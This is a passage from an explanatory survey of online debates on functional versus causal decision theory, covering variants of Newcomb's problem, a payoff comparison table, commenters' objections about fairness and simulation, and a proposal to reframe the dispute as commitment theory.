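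The essay also compares Newcomb's problem with a predictor that pays people for being two-boxers, and with a government that tortures believers in FDT. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that one can construct such a punishment for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair. Another reader questioned examples in which defenders of FDT let a causal agent escape a bad outcome by deciding to follow FDT, but do not allow it any other way of binding itself.

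*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the essay, tries to settle the dispute by comparing total scores. It first limits the comparison to problems in which agents know the whole set-up, including which simulations might be running, and predictors respond only to simulated actions. Under these limits, Newcomb's Revenge is no longer a strong objection to FDT. An FDT agent that knows it might be inside the demon's simulation takes both boxes, both in the simulation and in reality, and gets $1,001,000. It does badly only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it faces the original Newcomb's problem.

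If one allows such deception, the reply continues, one must also allow its mirror image. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor fills the box if the player would take *one* box in Newcomb's problem. The same goes for predictors that pay the followers of a named theory. The scores are:

| Problem | FDT | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
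| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor pays causal agents | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If mirror-image problems have equal weight, the last four rows cancel out, leaving only Newcomb's problem, where FDT is $999,000 ahead. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted when they proposed matching a problem that is unfair to Fiona with one that is unfair to Carl.

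The result depends on which problems one pairs. Schwarz presented Newcomb's Revenge as the counterpart of Newcomb's problem. If those two have equal weight and the Apology has none, FDT gets $1,001,000 in total and causal decision theory gets $1,002,000. Choosing between the two pairings by symmetry requires a prior view about which problems are alike, which is again the dispute about fairness.

One commenter on the reply asked why the simulated agent should know so much. If it knows that the real player faces Newcomb's Revenge, but its own problem looks like Newcomb's problem, it can infer that it is the simulation, and it is then useless as a prediction. The reply's author answered that without this knowledge, no problem can be solved in isolation. Suppose an agent might face a small Newcomb's problem with $1 and $1,000 at stake, or might be a simulation that determines the payoff in a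 Revenge with $1 million and $1 billion at stake. It will take both boxes in the small problem to raise the payoff in the large one. One therefore has to specify which problems are possible and how much weight each gets. The commenter accepted this, but doubted that an AI system could safely assume its beliefs about these problems are accurate.

Another commenter argued that under the reply's rules, causal decision theory also takes one box. A causal agent that cannot tell whether it is real or simulated must consider that it may be the simulation, in which case its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box. If this is right, FDT's $999,000 lead disappears. The commenter allowed that the theories may still recommend different choices when the predictor is perfect, because a causal agent does not accept that its real and simulated choices must match.

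A third commenter pointed out that one can just as reasonably define fairness so that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the predictor punishes whoever picks the causally more useful option. The author replied that everybody agrees on which outcomes are better, such as not dying in a desert. The commenter then asked whether that meant the outcome of a single decision or the outcome of having a certain algorithm.

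*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes the disagreement in similar terms: critics judge the branch in which the agent finds itself, while defenders judge the whole policy. It compares the bomb to ransomware. A firm that never pays ransoms will rarely suffer an attack, but an attacker who misjudges it will do great damage. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to honour a commitment once doing so is no longer beneficial, and in the essay's view the word "rational" does not settle the question.

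*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests using "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" for the study of which choices it would have been good to bind oneself to beforehand. FDT's recommendations would stay the same, but nobody would have to call burning to death rational. The author thinks this framing is easier to accept but ultimately incorrect, and remains closer to FDT's defenders.
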